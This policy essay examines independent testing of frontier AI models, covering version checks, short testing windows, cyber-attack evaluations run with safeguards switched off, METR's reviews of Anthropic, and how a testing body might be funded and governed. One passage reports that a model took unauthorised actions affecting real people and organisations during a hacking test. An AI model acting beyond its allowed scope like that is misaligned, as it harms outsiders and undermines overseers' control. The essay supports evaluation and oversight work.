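Developers often keep training a model while outsiders test it. Before release, they may also change its standing instructions or filters, or compress its weights to make it cheaper to run. UK AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network. The earlier version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

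That difference alone is weak evidence of improvement. Even if the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least three successes about a quarter of the time. But the later version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no earlier model had done, so it was probably stronger. If a score were published under the name "Claude Mythos Preview", readers would not know which version it came from.

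A model may not have a single released version. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher risk, so two customers can get different behaviour from a model with the same name.

Anyone can check that an open-weight model matches the tested one by calculating a hash of its weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of them changes. For a closed model, an inspector would have to watch the developer calculate the hash at the time of the test and again at release. The hash covers only the weights, so the inspector should also record the standing instructions, filters and default settings. Compressing the weights changes the hash, even if the model behaves almost as before. A mismatch should therefore lead to a short retest before anyone accuses the developer of cheating.

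A testing body without an inspector can check whether the released model matches the version it tested by sending both the same questions, using ordinary customer accounts to reach the released one. If models always answered the same question the same way, the body would need about 300 questions for a 95% chance of noticing a change that affects 1% of answers, and about 3,000 for one that affects 0.1%. The same arithmetic applies to rare side effects in drug trials. Because models' answers often vary, the body would need to ask more questions, repeating each one and comparing how often each answer appears. It could still miss a change that appears only in response to a rare phrase.

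Results can also go out of date after release. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose attaching conditions to every audit finding and withdrawing the finding automatically when those conditions no longer hold. They warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. A hacking score, for example, might lapse when the developer retrains the model or gives it a new tool.

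### What a short testing window rules out

METR had 10 business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. It could read the model's reasoning but ran only a few tests of its own (METR, 2026). Its preliminary assessment of the model's ability to do AI research relied mainly on trends from earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

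Ten days are enough to run a finished benchmark, because computers can work on many tasks at once. Elicitation takes longer, because each step depends on the last. A tester runs the model, reads the records, finds a tool that the model keeps misusing, repairs the tool and runs the test again. Suppose one round produces 500 records and each takes 20 minutes to read. Reading them all would take 167 hours, but two people working eight hours a day have only 160 hours in ten days. They could read a sample instead, but they might then miss a rare kind of cheating.

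A short window also leaves little time for experiments with people, such as checking whether beginners do better at laboratory work with the model's help. So failing to find a dangerous ability in ten days is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Showing that the model has a dangerous ability takes much less time, because one genuine, well-documented attack is enough. A permanent testing body could use a short window better than an evaluator starting from nothing, since it could prepare its tests on older models and connect to the developer's systems in advance.

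### UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

Since Claude Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones, a simulated network, in April 2026, UK AISI has built harder ones in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports results from the hardest, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes it as a company network whose security design had been reviewed, as a real one might be.

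GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network without human help in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the 12th, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, which suggests that the task wasn't trivial.

The results depend heavily on the test conditions. UK AISI switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test therefore shows that the model can break into a well-secured but undefended network if it starts with some extra access, but not that a customer could use the public version against a real company.

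*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) uses the time of the fastest run in its headline. That run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The median cost was $168.

Twelve successes in 12 runs also leave some uncertainty about the true success rate. The lowest rate r that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies

r¹² = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 0.78

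The model's true success rate on this network could therefore be as low as 78%. More runs would narrow the range, but they wouldn't show how well the model would do on a different network.

UK AISI expects to test other developers' models in future, and the setup error will make a fair comparison harder. If UK AISI corrects the error first, those models will face a harder task than OpenAI's did. If it doesn't, every result will have the same flaw. It would be best to correct the error and test Astra again. Twelve new runs would cost about $2,000, based on the median cost, but OpenAI would have to supply the same version again with its safeguards off.

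### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. METR also saw a private version. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the part on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The reviewers worked only from the private version. Anthropic had the right to block or redact their review but removed nothing.

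They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also read one confidential document containing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

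METR's next project was a much deeper study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment from Anthropic.

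METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The number varies with the method:

| Calculation | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

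METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the estimate may not hold for messier work.

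Access to private documents also showed that Anthropic was less certain than its public wording suggested, though that wording may have been accurate. The public version of the August report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two but called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

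This uncertainty matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers can't check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) for themselves. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and list the important evidence that was missing. But METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't tell whether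 they would have interpreted it differently.

### Turning access into evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that evaluators' access produces useful results. An evaluator may work in the developer's office and still ask the wrong questions or publish a conclusion that nobody else can check. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

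Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Competitors could then learn which safety methods work, outside scientists could form their own views, and weak evaluators would be easier to spot than if they released only a verdict. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. Six weeks after she wrote this, METR published its acceleration assessment without most of the key evidence, which shows how hard her standard is to meet when a developer controls the redactions.

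More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) in September. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with continuing access to its models and internal information. The signatories set five conditions:

- **Independence:** evaluators control what they write, disclose conflicts of interest, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
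- **Different viewpoints:** each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them publish their disagreements.
- **Transparency:** evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The redaction process has a time limit and may protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety.
- **Protection from retaliation:** the company can't punish evaluators for unwelcome findings, for example by suing them.
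- **Employee-level access:** evaluators can see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Anthropic has moved towards some of these conditions. In October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that METR staff were getting access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees, and that the company was working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, using Anthropic's equipment, but the company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

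The limit on redactions will probably cause the most disputes. Almost any useful detail about how a company trains its models could help a competitor, so the company could call it intellectual property. The limit would be stronger if someone other than the company decided what counts as intellectual property.

A body that compares developers also has to deal with unequal access. If company A hands over its incident records and company B doesn't, the report will describe A's failures and B will look safer. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that would show readers how far an audit relied on the company's word. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At the next level, which they see as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors would need more confidential information and would examine risks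 across the whole company. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

A testing body could print the assurance level next to each result and compare companies only at the same level. Readers could then see when two companies had accepted very different amounts of scrutiny. An auditor with excellent access can still run a bad test, however. Some of the proposal's contributors also work for organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which might carry out these audits.

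### A testing body as a target

A body that held unreleased models from every leading developer would be an obvious target for spies. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance per year of losing their model to thieves. The chance that all five lose their models in the same year is about 3 in a billion. If a testing body stores copies of all five and is as secure as one developer, that chance rises to about 2%. The risk to each model also roughly doubles, because thieves have two places to steal it from.

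Evaluators already attract attackers. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information. Because a developer can't recall stolen weights the way it can cancel a stolen key, a testing body should avoid storing weights unless a test requires it, and delete them afterwards. It could also give each developer's material to a separate team, so that one dishonest employee couldn't take everything.

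The tests themselves can cause harm too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a UK AISI hacking test. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, which was then its normal practice but no longer is. In the four earlier incidents that Anthropic disclosed, a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet. A body that runs many models without safeguards needs to isolate its test computers and check that isolation before every run.

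### Where to run the tests

The place where a test runs determines who could copy the weights and who could read the questions:

| Arrangement | Who could copy the weights | Who could read the questions | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's site | Developer only | Developer and tester | Staff and records are close at hand | The developer controls the equipment |
| Government facility | Developer and government | Government only | Testers can use classified questions | The weights have to leave the developer |
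| Sealed computing | Developer only | Tester only | Neither side has to reveal its secrets | Hard to set up for large models and agents |

Working on the developer's site can give evaluators access to interviews and internal data, both of which METR needed for its work at Anthropic. But when evaluators use company equipment, the company could in principle see their questions and notes. A tester who works this way should write new questions for the next model rather than reuse the old ones.

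Testing in a government facility keeps the questions secret, but the facility needs enough specialised chips to run a frontier model, and developers must trust the government with their most valuable files. An American company might hand those files to its own government but not to a foreign one, and a Chinese company would be even less likely to send an unreleased closed model to Washington.

Sealed computing, usually called confidential computing, is meant to protect both the weights and the questions. It uses chips that encrypt their memory, so even the owner of the machine can't easily read it. The developer supplies encrypted weights and the tester supplies encrypted questions. The chip issues a signed statement of which program and model files it has loaded. If both sides accept the statement, they release their keys, the model answers the questions inside the sealed memory, and only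 the tester receives the answers. If the released product runs on similar chips, the same kind of statement could confirm that it uses the tested weights.

Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in chips of this kind. A large model runs on many chips, and all of them need protection. Testing agents is harder still because they also need tools and simulated networks inside the sealed system. At least for now, the method therefore suits a set of secret questions better than a test like Zero Energy.

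A testing body would probably need all three arrangements. It could inspect records on the developer's premises, use sealed computing for secret question sets, and reserve a government facility for tests that involve classified information.

Some results would have to stay secret wherever the test took place. If a model finds a new way into widely used software, publishing the method before someone fixes the flaw would help attackers. The body could usually publish the score and the test conditions without the method. But secrecy can hide findings that embarrass a government or a developer, and CAISI has reportedly already been ordered to stop publishing capability reports. The body could at least disclose that it had withheld something, who made the decision and when they would review it.

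A testing body that classifies too much could also find a serious danger and be unable to tell the people who could act on it. The engineers who have to fix a dangerous model may not have security clearance, and testers in other countries may not be allowed to see the result.

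## Who would fund and govern a testing body

The people who pay for a testing body and choose its leaders can influence which models it tests, how hard the tests are and which results it publishes. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body that AI companies would mostly fund and the US government would oversee. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning one without government oversight.

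### Four possible forms

| Form | Who pays | Who appoints the leaders | Who writes the tests | Who runs the tests | How bias could enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Taxpayers, sometimes with company fees | Ministers or senior officials | Agency staff | Agency staff | Political pressure over what to test and publish |
| Self-regulatory organisation under a government agency | Member companies | Its board and its members | The organisation, with the agency's approval | The organisation or its contractors | Members' money and votes |
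| Industry body without government oversight | Founding companies | Founding companies | Company experts and the body's staff | The body or evaluators it approves | Founders decide who takes the test and what counts as a pass |
| Market of accredited private evaluators | Each tested company, or a common fund | Each evaluator's owners | The accrediting body or each evaluator | Private evaluators | Competition for customers |

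A government agency doesn't need to please the companies it tests, but it depends on the government of the day. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Trump administration replaced its original choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall then led the centre for only about three months before resigning in July. CAISI has also reportedly been under orders to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do.

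UK AISI is close to its government too. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. This helps findings reach ministers quickly, but could make it awkward for the institute to publish results that ministers dislike.

Private evaluators can specialise, and a bad one can lose its accreditation, but somebody has to decide who is qualified. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that required accreditation, but the question is fair. Checking an AI evaluator is harder for accreditation bodies than checking a water laboratory, because chemists agree on how to measure lead, while researchers don't yet agree on how to measure whether a model is dangerous.

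### Why the proposals rely on industry money

Existing government testers are much smaller than the regulators people compare them with. Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024, and the British government launched what became UK AISI with £100 million in 2023. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerages, has about 4,000 staff and spends more than $1 billion a year. The FDA had about 18,000 staff in 2022 and a budget of around $8 billion in 2023.

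The comparison is rough because the figures come from different years and the organisations do very different work. The FDA also inspects food factories, and FINRA supervises thousands of firms. A body that tests a handful of AI developers would need far fewer staff, but they would be unusually expensive to employ.

Most US civil servants can't earn more than about $200,000 a year, while experienced researchers at frontier developers often earn several times that. A testing body that employed 150 specialists at a total cost of $500,000 each would spend $75 million a year on them, more than seven times what Congress provided in 2024. Spending half as much on each would save $37.5 million, but many of the best candidates would go to the developers instead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes people who can test frontier models in a scientifically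 valid way as the scarcest resource.

Running standard benchmarks would cost much less than employing staff. Hugging Face estimates that a thorough round of tests costs $320,000, so quarterly rounds would cost about $1.3 million a year. Simulated networks, trials with human volunteers and chips for hosting closed models would add a lot to that, but industry money would probably still go mainly towards staff.

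Companies can fund the body without controlling it. A legislature can charge developers a compulsory fee and give the money to a public agency, as the US does with drug companies and the FDA. Industry funding is also politically attractive. Kahn expects the White House to like that AI companies would pay instead of taxpayers.

### How FINRA works, and its record

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 US brokerages. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA sets exams for brokers, inspects firms, and can fine members or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA, approves most of its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

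FINRA's members fund it through fees, and public members must outnumber industry representatives on its board. Brokerages elect some of the industry representatives, and the board appoints the public members. The Council on Foreign Relations warns of "composition drift", in which public members develop conflicts of interest and the board gradually loses sight of the public's priorities. On a hypothetical board of eight public members and seven from industry, one public member who hopes for a job at a large firm would be enough to tip the balance, while on a board split ten to five it would take three.

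Critics say FINRA is too lenient. Kahn recounts several complaints:

- Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring the brokerages that pay its bills over individual investors.
- Whistleblowers say it does little about problem brokers at major financial firms.
- Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, says some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules.
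- SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labelled no firm "restricted" in the first year it had the power to do so, although at least 13 seemed to deserve it.

A hypothetical example illustrates Bennett's complaint. If following a rule costs a firm $10 million a year and breaking it brings a $15 million fine one year in three, the firm saves an average of $5 million a year by breaking it. At the same rate of enforcement, the fine would have to exceed $30 million to make compliance cheaper.

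SLCG's finding is weaker evidence because the company advises law firms on securities disputes, it worked from public records, and a year is a short time in which to judge a new power. These complaints also don't show that a government agency would have done better. Both FINRA and the SEC, which is a government agency, missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, which collapsed in 2008.

FINRA's work also differs from what an AI testing body would do. It mainly checks whether firms follow rules about honesty, record-keeping and the treatment of customers, and doesn't measure which of two brokerages gives better advice. An AI body modelled on FINRA could copy its fees, board and relationship with a federal agency, but would have to build its scientific side from scratch.

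### What Hassabis proposed

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14, asks the United States to set up a standards body along FINRA's lines. It would work roughly like this:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and fixes a threshold on them. A model that reaches the threshold counts as "Frontier-class", and its developer becomes a "Frontier Lab".
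2. Frontier Labs share these models with the body for up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily.
3. The body tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and checks whether agents deceive people or try to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories help with tests that touch on national security.
4. The body updates its tests regularly, perhaps every quarter at first, and replaces those that have become too easy.
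5. Once the process has proved reliable, developers have to pass it before they can release a frontier model in the US.

The body would also encourage Frontier Labs to publish technical details of their models, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research. If the danger became serious, it could coordinate a slowdown among the labs. The rules would cover foreign and open-weight models as well as closed American ones, but exempt models below the threshold.

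Hassabis wants industry to provide most of the money, which would pay for computing and help attract top specialists. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he describes a board with mostly independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Representatives of industry, government and open-source developers would also sit on the board. He doesn't say who would appoint the independent members, though this would largely determine how independent they are.

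Developers would also help design the early tests. Hassabis wants the body to learn to write its own secret tests later, so that developers can't tailor their models to them. Starting with developers' help makes sense because much of the expertise is inside the companies. But a company that helps write a test learns what it covers, even if it never sees the final questions. To limit this advantage, the body could ask developers for ideas and have its own staff write the questions.

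Hassabis wants the benchmarks that define a frontier model to keep pace with progress, but a rising threshold would also exempt some of the models he is most worried about. Suppose the threshold is a score of 60 this year and 80 next year. An open-weight model that scores 70 next year would not be tested, although it would be more capable than some of the models that the body had to test this year. Hassabis told Axios that, within 18 months, open-source models could have dangerous abilities that no government could control.

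A fixed threshold would have the opposite fault, since ordinary models would soon pass it and the body would have to test hundreds of them. Two thresholds would be better. The body could use a rising one to decide which developers pay fees and submit their models for the full set of tests. It could also set a fixed threshold, based on specific dangerous abilities, and require a shorter test of any model that reaches it. The body could raise the fixed threshold when defences improve, for example after software companies have repaired the flaws that such models can exploit.

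Thirty days is longer than the ten business days that METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1. But "up to" 30 days sets no minimum, so a developer in a hurry could offer only three days.

### The White House plan

Hassabis published his proposal at a good moment, when Anthropic and OpenAI both had reason to want clear rules, even strict ones. In June, US export controls had led Anthropic to withdraw its most powerful models, and the company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return with no established procedure. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had vetted.

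Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who rarely agree, both called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who usually opposes technology regulation, thought it was better than direct government regulation, according to Kahn.

Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering something similar (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, Claims Journal, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. The plan would give a larger role in setting safety standards to both AI companies and Wall Street firms, which worry about AI-enabled hacking. It left open how to fund the regulator and what tests the regulator would require.

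The SEC seems an odd supervisor for AI testing, and Congress could give the role to an agency with more technical expertise. Kahn says the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them, but other agencies have similar arrangements. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, for example, oversees a private body that writes and enforces reliability standards for the power grid. That body may be a closer parallel than FINRA, because its standards are technical and one company's failure can cut off its neighbours' electricity.

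The plan then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (2026) attributes the lack of support to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

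### SAFA

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies began their discussions before September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on September 15. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch a body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

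SAFA would support outside testing before release, certify outside auditors, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and explain how developers should carry out their existing safety promises. In late September the working group was still debating whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted SAFA to add its own, according to Wallstreetcn.

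That choice will largely determine whether SAFA could make test results comparable. If it only certifies auditors, each developer could still have a different auditor, a different test and a different token budget. The results would be more trustworthy than developers' own, but readers couldn't compare them. SAFA could avoid this without running any tests itself, by requiring every auditor to use the same protocol and publish the same types of figures.

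The list of possible leaders shows how few people know the field well and have no ties to it. The working group discussed Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano as scientific advisers. METR reviews Anthropic's safety claims, while Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Names for the top posts included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. Some of the people on the list had not been formally approached.

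On September 29, days after the SAFA report, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that it includes outside audits and that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. For now, the government prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, an approach the vice president praised, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, is more critical and describes the terms as an invitation to companies to "police yourselves".

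Someone has to decide who is qualified to do the accord's outside audits, and SAFA could take on that role. But the companies that need to pass those audits would then be choosing the body that licenses the auditors. Not all the founders think self-regulation is enough, either. Amodei has called for a government agency like the one that oversees aviation. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that included testing, auditing and embedded evaluators.

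### When the tested company pays

Credit rating agencies are the usual example of what can go wrong when companies pay for their own evaluation. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors mostly paid for ratings until the 1970s, when the agencies began charging the companies and banks that issued the bonds. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate bonds backed by risky home loans. The agencies gave many of these bonds their highest rating, and large numbers of them later collapsed. The Council on Foreign Relations considers this the closest parallel to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

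The payment did most damage in combination with choice. A bank could ask several agencies for an opinion and hire the most generous one, so a strict agency lost business. The same could happen in a market of AI evaluators. Suppose three evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a particular danger, and their mistakes are independent. If a developer hires all three and publishes only the most favourable report, the chance that this report misses the danger is

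1 − (1 − 0.2)³ = 0.488, or about 49%

If someone else picks one of the evaluators at random, the chance stays at 20%. No evaluator in this example is dishonest. If evaluators also became more lenient to win customers, the 20% chance would rise too.

A single body with compulsory membership would stop developers from shopping around like this. Carmakers often pay for Euro NCAP's crash tests but can't change the procedure, which suggests that a company can pay for its own test without compromising it.

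An AI testing body would depend on far fewer companies than FINRA does. Five members paying equal shares would each provide 20% of the budget, and the largest might provide 40% if fees were based on revenue. If membership were voluntary, that member could threaten to leave after a bad result. FINRA has thousands of members, and few of them could leave without giving up their business.

A compulsory fee set several years ahead would remove most of this threat. A voluntary body could remove some of it by asking founders to pay for five years in advance, with no refund if they leave. It could also hold enough in reserve to keep operating if its biggest member left.

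Some critics reject self-regulation whatever the safeguards. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, calls it "not viable" and considers conflicts of interest inevitable, Kahn reports. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio sees the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wants a precise plan for making it mandatory. He also wants independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. His position seems more useful because he specifies what would make a voluntary body acceptable. A founding agreement could, for instance, set the date on which members will support a legal requirement.

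### Smaller and open-weight developers

Companies outside the founding group worry that large developers will write rules that suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them and whose interests they should protect. Cohere competes with these companies, so it has an interest too. But the founders could gain from an expensive test, because a fee of $5 million a year, for example, could ruin a start-up but would hardly matter to Google.

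Hassabis proposes to address this by exempting models below the threshold and giving open-source developers seats on the board. The exemption would protect most start-ups and universities, but not a small company that builds one very capable model. Fees in proportion to revenue would help such a company, since a developer that gives its model away would pay little or nothing.

Open-weight developers also face a problem that lower fees can't solve. Hassabis expects developers to work with the body to fix serious faults found after release, but open-weight developers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. A fair test might therefore hold open-weight models to a stricter standard before release, and their developers would see that as discrimination. The body should publish its reasons for any stricter standard, and the board members who vote on it should not work for companies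 that sell closed models.

SAFA may have the opposite problem at first, with too few developers taking part. Wallstreetcn reports that Meta and many open-source developers probably won't be in the first round of assessments, though they could come under SAFA's standards if their models reach the threshold. Members would take tests that some competitors avoid, and buyers would see no results for some models they might want to compare. SAFA could fill some of the gaps by testing open-weight models without asking their developers, since anyone can download them.

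### Standing outside the United States

A US body's results would affect people in countries that had no say in its design. The Council on Foreign Relations expects allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to resist accepting an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. It also expects the public to distrust a body that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear and ignores effects on jobs, privacy and inequality.

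Other countries might use its results anyway. If foreign developers had to pass the test to sell in the US, most would probably take it, and their own governments could save money by relying on the result. Kahn points out that many countries already rely on the FDA's decisions about drugs. But the FDA is a public agency with a long record. A new body founded by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to earn other countries' trust, and it would be grading its founders' foreign competitors from the start.

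Commercial rules also do not cover models that nobody intends to sell. A government could build one for its armed forces and never submit it to a body that controls only access to the US market.

The body could improve its standing by giving foreign experts seats on its board and by publishing its protocols so that institutes in the Network could repeat the tests. Open-weight models would be a good place to start, because every institute could run the same files. If laboratories in London, Tokyo and Washington got the same scores, other governments would have a reason to trust the method, whoever paid for it.

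### Separating standards, infrastructure and evaluation

The Council on Foreign Relations doesn't conclude from these objections that the US should drop the idea. Its authors, who include former senior AI officials at the National Security Agency and NIST, propose dividing the work into three parts, with separate organisations and finances from the beginning:

- **Safety specifications** define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only neutral money from outside the industry would pay for them.
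- **Infrastructure** is the shared equipment and software for testing. AI companies would pay for it, perhaps through an engineering body such as MLCommons, and every evaluator could use it.
- **Evaluation** is the testing itself.

Under this plan, developers could pay for expensive equipment without buying influence over the pass mark. Writing specifications is also fairly cheap. Thirty specialists at $400,000 each would cost $12 million a year, which governments and foundations could afford between them.

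Infrastructure can affect the results because it includes the scaffold, and the choice of scaffold can change which model ranks first. If a group of developers built the common scaffold, they could favour their own models, perhaps unintentionally, without changing the pass mark. The organisation that writes the specifications should therefore approve the scaffold, the token limits and the grader, and change them only on a published schedule.

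Evaluation is the hardest part to fund, because it needs both a lot of money and the most independence. A pooled compulsory fee, with each developer paying according to its revenue, would suit it best. An independent board would assign evaluators to models and regularly rotate the assignments. A public agency could do the tests that need classified information, and private evaluators could do most of the others. SAFA can't make anyone pay, so its nearest substitute would be a multi-year fund under independent trustees.

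Dividing the work could make tests slower to correct, which is a problem when some need replacing every few months. The people who run tests learn which questions are broken and which limits are too low, but they would have to persuade another organisation to change them. The organisations could share staff and records for technical corrections, as long as developers had no vote on what counts as a pass.

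## What legal power the body would have, and what a result would lead to

A testing body could have the legal power to obtain a model, publish test results, require changes to the model, and block its release. It could also have some of these powers without the others. Euro NCAP, for example, publishes a car's poor safety rating but can't stop anyone from selling the car. The FDA can keep a drug off the market but publishes only part of the evidence.

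### Who holds each power today

| Power | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain a model | Only by agreement with the developer | The European Commission can demand access | Only by agreement with the developer |
| Publish results | Agencies can, but CAISI is reportedly under orders not to report on leading models' capabilities | The Commission can, but must protect trade secrets | UK AISI publishes some of its results |
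| Require changes | No federal law written for frontier models | The Commission can | No law written for frontier models |
| Block release | No dedicated power, but export controls have had this effect | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | No dedicated power |

Private evaluators such as Epoch AI can publish what they find about a released model, but they have no right to see an unreleased one. A developer that gives them access can also limit what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR's report on its research speed.

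### The June executive order

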